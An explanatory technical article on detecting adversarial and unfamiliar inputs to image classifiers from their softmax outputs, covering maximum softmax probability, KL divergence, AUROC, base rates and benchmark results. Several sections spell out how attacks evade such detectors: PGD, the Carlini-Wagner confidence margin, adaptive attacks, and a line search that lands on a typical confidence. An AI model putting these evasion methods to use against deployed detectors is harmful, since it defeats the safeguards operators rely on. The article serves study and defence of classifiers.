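# Detecting Adversarial and Abnormal Inputs from the Softmax Output of Neural Networks

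## Softmax outputs, abnormal inputs and how a detector is judged

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Most such networks end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, one for each class. An ordinary classifier of this kind has no output for "none of these", so a digit classifier given a photograph of a truck still spreads its probabilities over the ten digits and selects one. It may also assign a high probability to the wrong digit when someone has deliberately altered the input.

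Softmax-based detection methods flag an input as adversarial or abnormal when the classifier's output probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, differ from those that ordinary inputs produce. They are appealing largely because the classifier already computes these numbers, so the simplest detectors need no second network and no retraining. However, anyone who can alter the input can also alter these numbers, and detectors that do well on ordinary tests often fail against an attacker who targets them.

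### Logits and softmax

The raw scores are the logits. A network with K classes computes K of them, z₁ to z_K, and each can be any real number. The softmax turns the i-th logit into the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probabilities are therefore about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth), and the classifier predicts the first class. The 0.94 is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which people often read as the classifier's confidence.

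Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 4, 1 and 0. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e¹⁰, so the factor cancels, as it would for any other constant. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 3, for example, always makes one class about 20 times as probable as the other. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, information that some detectors use.

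The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. Raising the top logit in the example from 4 to 6 increases its probability from 0.94 to 0.99 and shrinks the other two classes' combined share sevenfold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave this as the reason softmax classifiers so often make wrong predictions with high confidence. An MSP of 0.99 does not mean that the classifier is right 99% of the time.

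### Three kinds of input worth catching

A detector may have any of three jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

The most modest goal is to catch natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input natural if somebody created it benignly, which includes everything in the usual training and test sets. Even good classifiers make mistakes on such inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, mislabelled about 5% of the test images, and their network for the harder 100-class version mislabelled about 21%. The mislabelled images need not be unusual, but a useful detector would still flag the errors.

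An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed a digit classifier typeface letters, shrunken photographs and random noise. Usually none of the classifier's labels is right for such an input, so the only good response is to decline to classify it. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting OOD inputs and predicting ordinary errors as separate problems, and left adversarial examples to a different paper.

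An attacker makes an adversarial example by slightly changing a natural input that the classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses that label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A person still sees the same thing in the changed image, so it still has a correct label. A detector that rejects the image prevents a wrong answer but does not provide the correct one.

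Abnormal inputs consist of OOD inputs and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples differ from the rest because an attacker searches for exceptions to the patterns a detector relies on, which affects every test of a detector. If misclassified digits have a lower MSP than correctly classified ones in one large sample, they probably will in the next sample from the same source. But a pattern found in past attacks may hold only because those attackers had no reason to break it.

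### Making an adversarial example

Researchers normally limit how much the attacker may change an input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most 8 levels. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to label it a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this rule matches real threats poorly, but they argue that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

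The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. It reuses the machinery of training. In training, the gradient shows how to change the network's weights so as to lower the loss, a measure of error. In an attack the weights stay fixed, and the gradient shows how to change the pixels so as to raise it. The steps are these:

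1. Start from a random point within the budget around the natural image x.
2. Compute the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the true class, and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
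5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and if need be start again from another random point.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

where y is the true label, L the loss and Π the projection. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 and the budget is 8, so that it may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, steps of 2 take it to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. A targeted attack runs the same loop but lowers the loss on the label the attacker has chosen.

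An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε, which is enough against an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM cut this to 6.4% with a large ε of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. PGD's extra steps matter more against networks that have some resistance. The same team trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. It scored 87.3% on natural images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

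PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. PGD remains in wide use, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for judging defences.

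### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a number for each input, called the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is on the accepted side of the threshold, the system returns the classifier's label. Otherwise it raises an alarm or, in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017), returns "NOT SURE". The simplest softmax detector uses the MSP as its score and flags any input whose MSP is below the threshold.

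Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of abnormal inputs it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of natural inputs it flags. A stricter threshold flags more inputs of both kinds, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the FPR. Careful researchers therefore report the TPR at a fixed FPR, often 5%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against tuning the threshold on the test data, since that makes the detector look better than it will be in use.

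To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen natural one. For example, let the suspicion score be one minus the MSP, and suppose that four natural inputs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, while three abnormal ones score 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40. The abnormal input has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.10 catches two of the three abnormal inputs but also flags one of the four natural ones. Raising the threshold above 0.30 avoids that false alarm but catches only one abnormal input.

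A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score abnormal inputs as more normal than natural ones. This rarely happens by chance, but an attacker can cause it by optimising inputs against the score.

A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable, because AUROC does not depend on how rare abnormal inputs are. Suppose that a classifier receives 100,000 inputs and that an attacker has tampered with one in every 1,000. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% catches 99 of the 100 attacked inputs, but it also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 natural ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Detecting every attack would hardly change that percentage, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

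Security researchers know this as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that staff would by then have stopped paying attention. The harm from false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Having a slower model recheck a thousand inputs unnecessarily may be acceptable, but wrongly blocking a thousand customers probably is not. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, and considering the curve only up to false positive rates that an operator could accept.

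### What the attacker knows

All these rates depend on which attacks the test includes, and those depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner separate three cases. In the weakest, a non-adaptive attack, the attacker targets the classifier and does not know about any detector. In the intermediate case, the attacker knows what sort of detector is in place but cannot see the trained version. The attacker can train a substitute and attack that instead, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. In the strongest, a white-box adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and all its parameters and attacks the detector and classifier together.

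Many papers call the middle case black-box, though the term is loose. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a black-box attacker as someone who knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries. If the answers include softmax probabilities or logits, the attacker can use them to estimate gradients. If they include only the predicted label, attacks are still possible, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

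Security practice judges a system by how well it resists the strongest attacker. This follows the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input can qualify. A hidden threshold seems a poor candidate, since an attacker who sees which inputs the system rejects can work it out. They also call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no evidence about later attacks.

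Real attackers are often less thorough than this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A detector that stops only crude attacks therefore has some practical value. But a test against crude attacks cannot show how well the detector will work once attackers have a reason to study it, which is why NIST also wants defences tested against strong adaptive attacks.

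An adaptive attack on a detector must make the classifier give the wrong label while keeping the detection score below the threshold. The usual method runs PGD on a single loss, the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score, but the weight λ is hard to choose. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes how such attacks waste their perturbation budget, for example by pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. The two gradients also often point in opposite directions, so a step toward one aim undoes progress toward the other. The paper's attack works at each step only on whichever aim the image does not yet meet, and removes the part of that step that would interfere with the other.

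This makes a failed adaptive attack hard to interpret, because the detector may be strong or the attacker may have chosen a bad λ. Bryniarski and colleagues count an attack as a success only if it meets both conditions at a stated false positive rate. They report results at 5%, a common setting, and at 50%, where the detector rejects half of all natural inputs.

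## The largest softmax probability as a warning of unfamiliar inputs

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging any input with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). They meant the rule as a baseline, a method that takes little compute and that any more elaborate detector should beat. Its only setting is the threshold, and building it requires no examples of abnormal inputs. Researchers call detectors like this post-hoc because they work on a network that has already been trained.

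Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the rule on two tasks. In the first, they ran each classifier on its test set and measured how well MSP separated the inputs the classifier labelled correctly from those it did not. In the second, they mixed the test set with inputs from other sources and measured how well MSP separated the test inputs from the others. They reported the AUROC for both tasks.

### Results on images, text and speech

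On the first task, the AUROC was 97% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. The signal was weakest for the classifier that made the most mistakes. Even an AUROC of 97% leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. The MNIST classifier mislabelled only 1.7% of its test images. The average precision of the alarms was 48%, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing, but on average about half the alarms were still false.

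The second task produced a wider spread of results. These are some of them, with the average MSP that each classifier gave to the unfamiliar inputs:

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST | handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
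| MNIST | typeface letters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| newspaper text | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| newspaper text | weblogs | 61% | 93% |

For CIFAR-10, MSP scored 96% on scenes and noise combined. With the digit classifier, it detected handwritten characters from other alphabets more reliably than printed letters, even though the handwritten characters look more like handwritten digits.

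The last two rows come from a network trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The 61% for weblogs is the weakest result in the study. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are unusually close to the training data. Most words in a blog post are used as they are in a newspaper, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag these texts at all.

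When Hendrycks and Gimpel added street, subway or restaurant noise to speech recordings, one speech recogniser made more than twice as many errors, and MSP separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of 98% or more. A second recogniser, with a different architecture, was barely affected, with an error rate of 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. For this recogniser, MSP's AUROC was only 68% for restaurant noise and averaged 80% over all the unfamiliar recordings. MSP therefore mainly detects inputs that confuse the classifier, and unfamiliar inputs don't always do so. An extra module that tried to reconstruct the input, and had been trained on artificially noisy speech, raised the average to 97%.

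### Misleading confidence, useful ranking

The Gaussian noise in the table consists of random pixel values, like television static. The digit classifier gave this noise an average MSP of 91%, which, taken at face value, means a 91% chance that the noise showed a particular digit. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

Both figures can be true because real digits usually score even higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so detection relies on how an input's confidence compares with that of natural inputs. If every digit had an MSP of 0.999 and every noise image 0.99, a threshold of 0.995 would separate them perfectly, even though the classifier would be 99% confident in its prediction for each noise image.

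An MSP that is low for one classifier can also be ordinary for another. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network's MSP averaged 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images, which were unfamiliar to it, while the CIFAR-100 network's MSP averaged 0.75 on its own natural test images.

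An operator must therefore set the threshold separately for each classifier, using natural inputs. One way is to run a few thousand held-out natural inputs through the network and choose the threshold that 5% of them fall below. At that threshold, a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss most unfamiliar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85% against photographs of house numbers, but with 5% false alarms it caught only about 22% of the photographs.

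These results are also lower than those of the original study. Across four sets of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was between 85% and 87% for the CIFAR-10 network and between 69% and 74% for the CIFAR-100 network. MSP's AUROC evidently depends heavily on the network and the unfamiliar images used.

### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence

It is not obvious why MSP works, because ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs and so never directly rewards a network for being unsure about them. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trace the effect to two by-products of training: how a network arranges its classes and how its features respond to inputs that lack familiar patterns.

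Before the softmax, a network reduces an input to a list of numbers called features, which together form a vector z. The final layer stores a weight vector wᵢ for each class. Leaving aside a constant that tends to be small, the logit for class i is

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{z} = \|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{z}\|\cos\theta_i$$

where ‖**z**‖ is the length of the feature vector and θᵢ is the angle between it and the class's weight vector. A logit is large when the features are strong and point in that class's direction.

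MSP is low near a decision boundary, where two classes tie. At a 5% false alarm rate, an unfamiliar input is flagged only if its MSP is lower than that of 95% of natural inputs. How easily this happens depends on how much room there is between the classes. Training pulls the examples of each class into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best arrangement has weight vectors of equal length, spread evenly (120 degrees apart for three classes). This arrangement also leaves the most room for low-confidence inputs. The trained networks they measured came fairly close to it, although related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

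To test whether the arrangement of the weight vectors matters, they trained a small network on three of the ten digits, fixing the weight vectors in various positions and letting the rest of the network learn around them. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spread version and one that learned its own weight vectors had a high AUROC against Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

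Unfamiliar inputs land between the clusters partly because a deep network acts as a filter. Its layers learn to respond most strongly to patterns that distinguish the training classes. A picture of a shirt contains few of the strokes that make up digits, so it tends to produce weak features or a combination of features that no digit produces. When the classes are well arranged, either change brings the logits closer together, which lowers the MSP.

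Pearce and colleagues sum this up in a deliberately simplified formula for K classes:

$$\mathrm{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,\exp\left(-\|\mathbf{z}\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)\right)}$$

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the nearest class's weight vector, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 8 and c = 0.9, the MSP is 0.997. Halving the length lowers the MSP to 0.86, and also reducing c to 0.6 lowers it to 0.66.

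To test the filtering idea beyond a few chosen datasets, the same researchers trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They then fed it more than 100 million random patterns and examined those it gave the highest confidence for each digit. These patterns were noisy, but all had features resembling the training digits.

The mechanism is unreliable. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image datasets and tested them against the other four. MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, and entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probabilities, averaged 88.4%. They then replaced the softmax score with an estimate of how common an input's features were in training, which raised the average to 92.6%, 4.2 points above entropy. They attribute this gain to two weaknesses of the softmax: it can be very confident about features unlike any in the training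 data, and it gives low confidence to natural inputs that fall between two classes.

They blame overlapping features for the remaining 7.4 points. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. The loss from overlap was 17.5 points for the network trained on CIFAR-100. The breakdown depends on an accurate estimate of common features, so some of the 7.4 points may instead reflect errors in that estimate.

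Networks pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs did far better, with an average AUROC of 99.0% for MSP. However, they were separating datasets as different as satellite images, pets and flowers.

### Why confidence must sometimes rise far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that many networks become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. For almost any input and any confidence level below 100%, multiplying all the input's values by a suitable number makes the network at least that confident in some class.

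The proof follows the input outward along a straight line:

1. Each neuron either passes its value on or blocks it. As long as this pattern of passing and blocking stays the same, the whole network is a simple linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many neurons and so finitely many patterns, which divide all possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.
2. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line. It can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some point it stays in one region for good.
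3. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(**v**ᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where **v**ᵢ and aᵢ are fixed. Let k be the class with the largest **v**ᵢ · x. Its lead over any other class j is

$$\alpha(\mathbf{v}_k - \mathbf{v}_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

4. The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays the same. The lead therefore grows without limit, and the softmax probability of class k approaches 1.

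For example, suppose three classes have logits of 0.5α, 0.3α and 0.1α in the last region. Increasing only the input's scale, α, from 1 to 10 raises the leading class's probability from 0.40 to 0.87, and increasing it to 50 raises the probability to 0.99995.

The theorem covers networks built from the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU and with average or max pooling. It does not cover some modern networks, such as transformers, whose attention and normalisation layers are not linear within regions. It also does not strictly cover the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is almost identical to it for large values. The proof requires that no two classes have identical **v** in the last region, since they might then stay tied forever. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable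 in a normally trained network. The words "almost any" exclude the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

A more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image multiplied by a large enough number is no longer a valid image, and the theorem does not directly apply. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for their MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for the network trained on house numbers. They then reduced any pixel value above the permitted maximum to that maximum. In each of the four datasets they tried, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had an MSP above 95%. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the pixel values reach the maximum, so the image is valid but nearly white,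 with a few dark specks. An attacker can more directly search for noise that gets high confidence.

Not all classifiers are highly confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance from the input to each training example. As those distances grow, the logits approach zero, so every class gets about the same probability. For ReLU networks, they conclude that rescaling the logits or adding an option to reject inputs cannot prevent high confidence far from the data.

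The theorem is consistent with the account of Pearce and colleagues, in which multiplying an input strengthens its features and strong features lead to high confidence. They dispute how much the theorem matters for images. Moving far out along a line is the obvious way to make an unusual input on a two-dimensional graph, but unfamiliar photographs are rarely unusual in this way, and they question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for MSP, but only tests can show how well MSP performs on unfamiliar photographs.

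### How MSP compares on recent benchmarks

MSP is still a standard baseline a decade later. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between OOD detectors, describes detectors that use the classifier's response, beginning with MSP, as the earliest and still the most cited. Most benchmarks now use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They separate near OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far OOD images, which do not.

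On one such benchmark, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists an AUROC of 83.3% for MSP on near OOD images and 90.1% on far ones. Methods that adjust the logits before computing a score improve little on MSP there. The highest AUROC listed with it for far images is 91.7%, from a method that scores three points below MSP on near ones. A well-known detector based on distances between features does much worse than MSP on both, with 61.9% on near images and 74.7% on far ones.

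Near OOD images are a general weakness of post-hoc detectors, whose performance often levels off there, as *BootOOD* (2025) notes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially hard test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They collected 655 images from its validation set that turned out to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One, for instance, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives results for four of the classifiers, with the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false alarm rate:

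| Classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, best of 21 | Caught, MSP | Caught, best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.8% | 74.2% | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 81.4% | 21.7% | 31.0% |
| EVA02-L | 74.4% | 84.2% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 75.3% | 81.0% | 19.8% | 35.6% |

ResNet50 is an older network with 26 million parameters, and DINOv3-7B is a recent one with 6.7 billion. The AUROC of MSP hardly differs between them, whereas that of the best alternative is almost seven points higher on DINOv3-7B. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, because the best detector for each network is chosen after seeing the results. Switching from MSP to a better score helps on this test, but none of the 21 catches more than 36% of these images at a 5% false alarm rate.

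The ranking of detectors also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors on average. No detector was best for every version, and several of the leading ones did well mainly on networks trained in the original way. Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly.

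Krumpl and colleagues also found that MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified natural images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified natural images with only 67.7%. A detector that compares an input's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data scored 89.1% and 84.0% on the same two tasks. MSP is low for difficult natural photographs as well as for unfamiliar images, so it often confuses the two. This sensitivity to difficult images helps it catch the classifier's own mistakes, where it reached 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

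## Adversarial images that the classifier is confident about

Low MSP is a fairly good sign that a classifier has made an ordinary mistake. Adversarial examples are also mistakes, so it was reasonable to hope that low confidence would expose attacks too. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes early confidence-based detectors as based on the assumption that adversarial changes lower confidence. Some attacks do lower it, but mainly because they stop as soon as the label changes.

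### Measuring the distance from a uniform output

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, measured how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution, in which each of the K classes has probability 1/K. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p)$$

Here H(p) is the entropy of the output. The divergence is 0 for a uniform output and has a maximum of ln K (about 2.30 for ten classes) when one class has all the probability. The detector flags inputs with low divergence, which is the same as flagging those with high entropy, since ln K is fixed. Unlike MSP, which uses only the top probability, the divergence depends on all of them. If the top class has a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 1.61 when a single other class has the rest and 0.51 when the other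 nine share it equally.

Many attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so the resulting image lies just past a decision boundary. At the boundary the two leading classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 0.5, and with ten classes the divergence cannot exceed 1.61. A natural image with an MSP of 0.99 has a divergence of about 2.22 if the other classes share the remainder equally. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore considered attacks that stop at around 50% confidence easy to detect, though they gave no detection rate for the divergence score.

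### An attacker who keeps the divergence typical

The paper also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker altered correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in at most 1,000 steps of 1/255, while trying to keep the divergence within a band around its average for natural images. A penalty that grew without limit near either edge of the band ruled out outputs that were too confident or too uncertain.

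| Allowed distance from the average divergence | Attempts that succeeded | ℓ2 change | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

The ℓ2 change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. An ℓ2 change of 0.43 spread evenly over them moves each value by about 2 levels out of 255, and a change of 1.38 moves each by about 6.

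Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker who wants a typical softmax output must accept a more conspicuous image. The change to the image did triple in size, but they did not test whether people notice the difference. The last two rows also suggest that the search was weak. The success rate rose from 63% to 70% when the band was halved, even though any image that fits the narrower band also fits the wider one. This means that the search had missed solutions.

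The penalty itself may have hindered the attack. An attack that moves in small steps from one confident label to another has to pass close to a tie between labels, where the divergence is at most 1.61. If the permitted band lies above that value, the penalty discourages the step that changes the label. A better attack would ignore the detector until the label had changed and then adjust the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the softmax detector "can already be bypassed", and suggested combining several detectors so that an attacker would have to satisfy all of them at once.

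### Asking for a confident mistake

An attacker can also request high confidence from the start. The best-known way comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack searches for a change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where t is the label the attacker wants and the zᵢ are the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The constant c sets how much weight the second term gets, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated trial.

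The difference inside f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, so it is negative once the target class has the largest logit. Because of the outer maximum, f stops falling when the target's logit exceeds the next largest by κ. After that, the attack can improve its objective only by making the change to the image smaller. The attacker therefore uses κ to set the desired logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits.

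With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, where a detector that looks for low confidence has a good chance of catching the adversarial image. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. With ten classes, a margin of κ guarantees an MSP of at least 1/(1 + 9e^(−κ)), which is 0.94 for κ = 5 and 0.9996 for κ = 10.

Carlini and Wagner also used κ to make adversarial examples that work on networks the attacker cannot see. They trained two digit classifiers, each on half of MNIST, and attacked one of them. The share of the resulting images that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Fooling a network trained with defensive distillation, in which one network learns from another's softmax outputs, took a higher κ, but at κ = 40 the images fooled it just as reliably. An attacker without access to the target therefore has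 a reason to aim for high confidence even if there is no detector.

### MSP under ordinary PGD

PGD has no κ, but it can still produce confident errors because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. At that point, the loss rises mainly because the true class loses probability, which usually goes to the wrong class. How much probability shifts depends on the budget.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the effect on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked 500 test images per run with 10 steps of PGD, without trying to evade any detector. Using low MSP to detect attacks gave an AUROC of 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, all worse than guessing. The energy score, a popular alternative computed from the logits, gave almost identical results.

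The 14 networks were not unusual, since on them the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.890. An attack not designed to evade MSP still defeats it, because the attack's objective makes the classifier confident in the wrong class. With a larger perturbation budget, the detector scores the attacked images as more normal.

### Why flagging high confidence does not help for long

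To catch these attacks as well as inputs with unusually low confidence, a defender would need two thresholds, accepting only inputs whose MSP lies between them. For a false alarm rate of 5%, that range might leave out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of natural inputs. Flagging only unusually high confidence would work well on these attacks, because reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.023 into 0.977, and the results at the two smaller budgets become 0.895 and 0.630. But the AUROC for house numbers would fall from 0.890 to 0.110, and the detector would miss attacks that stop at the boundary.

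This combined rule catches both the timid attack and the overconfident one. It fails against an attacker who can choose the confidence level, and anyone who can produce a very confident mistake can do that:

1. Run PGD until the classifier gives the image a wrong label with very high confidence, say 0.9999.
2. Draw a straight line from the natural image to the attacked one. Every image on the line is within the budget, because none of its pixels has changed by more than the same pixel in the attacked image.
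3. Somewhere on the line, the prediction switches for the last time to the final wrong label. Two classes tie at that point, so the MSP is at most 0.5.
4. From there to the end of the line the label stays wrong, and the MSP changes continuously from at most 0.5 to 0.9999. It must therefore take every value in between.

Wherever the defender puts the normal range between those two values, some images on the line fall inside it and still have the wrong label. The same applies to the KL divergence, which also changes continuously along the line. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels makes the match slightly inexact, but the attacker only has to land within a range. Carlini and Wagner observed that the target's logit rises almost in proportion to the distance along such a line, so the attacker should be able to find a suitable point by halving the distance a few times.

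The argument also weakens the idea that an adversarial image needs a larger change to produce a typical softmax output. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 4/255 keeps the ℓ2 change to a CIFAR-10 image to at most 0.87, well below the 1.38 that the constrained attack of 2016 needed. Within that limit, Kalita and Singh's classifier was more confident about the PGD image than the natural one in about 90% of random pairs, and versions of the same PGD images with lower confidence required no larger change. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the extra change in the earlier test came from an inefficient search.

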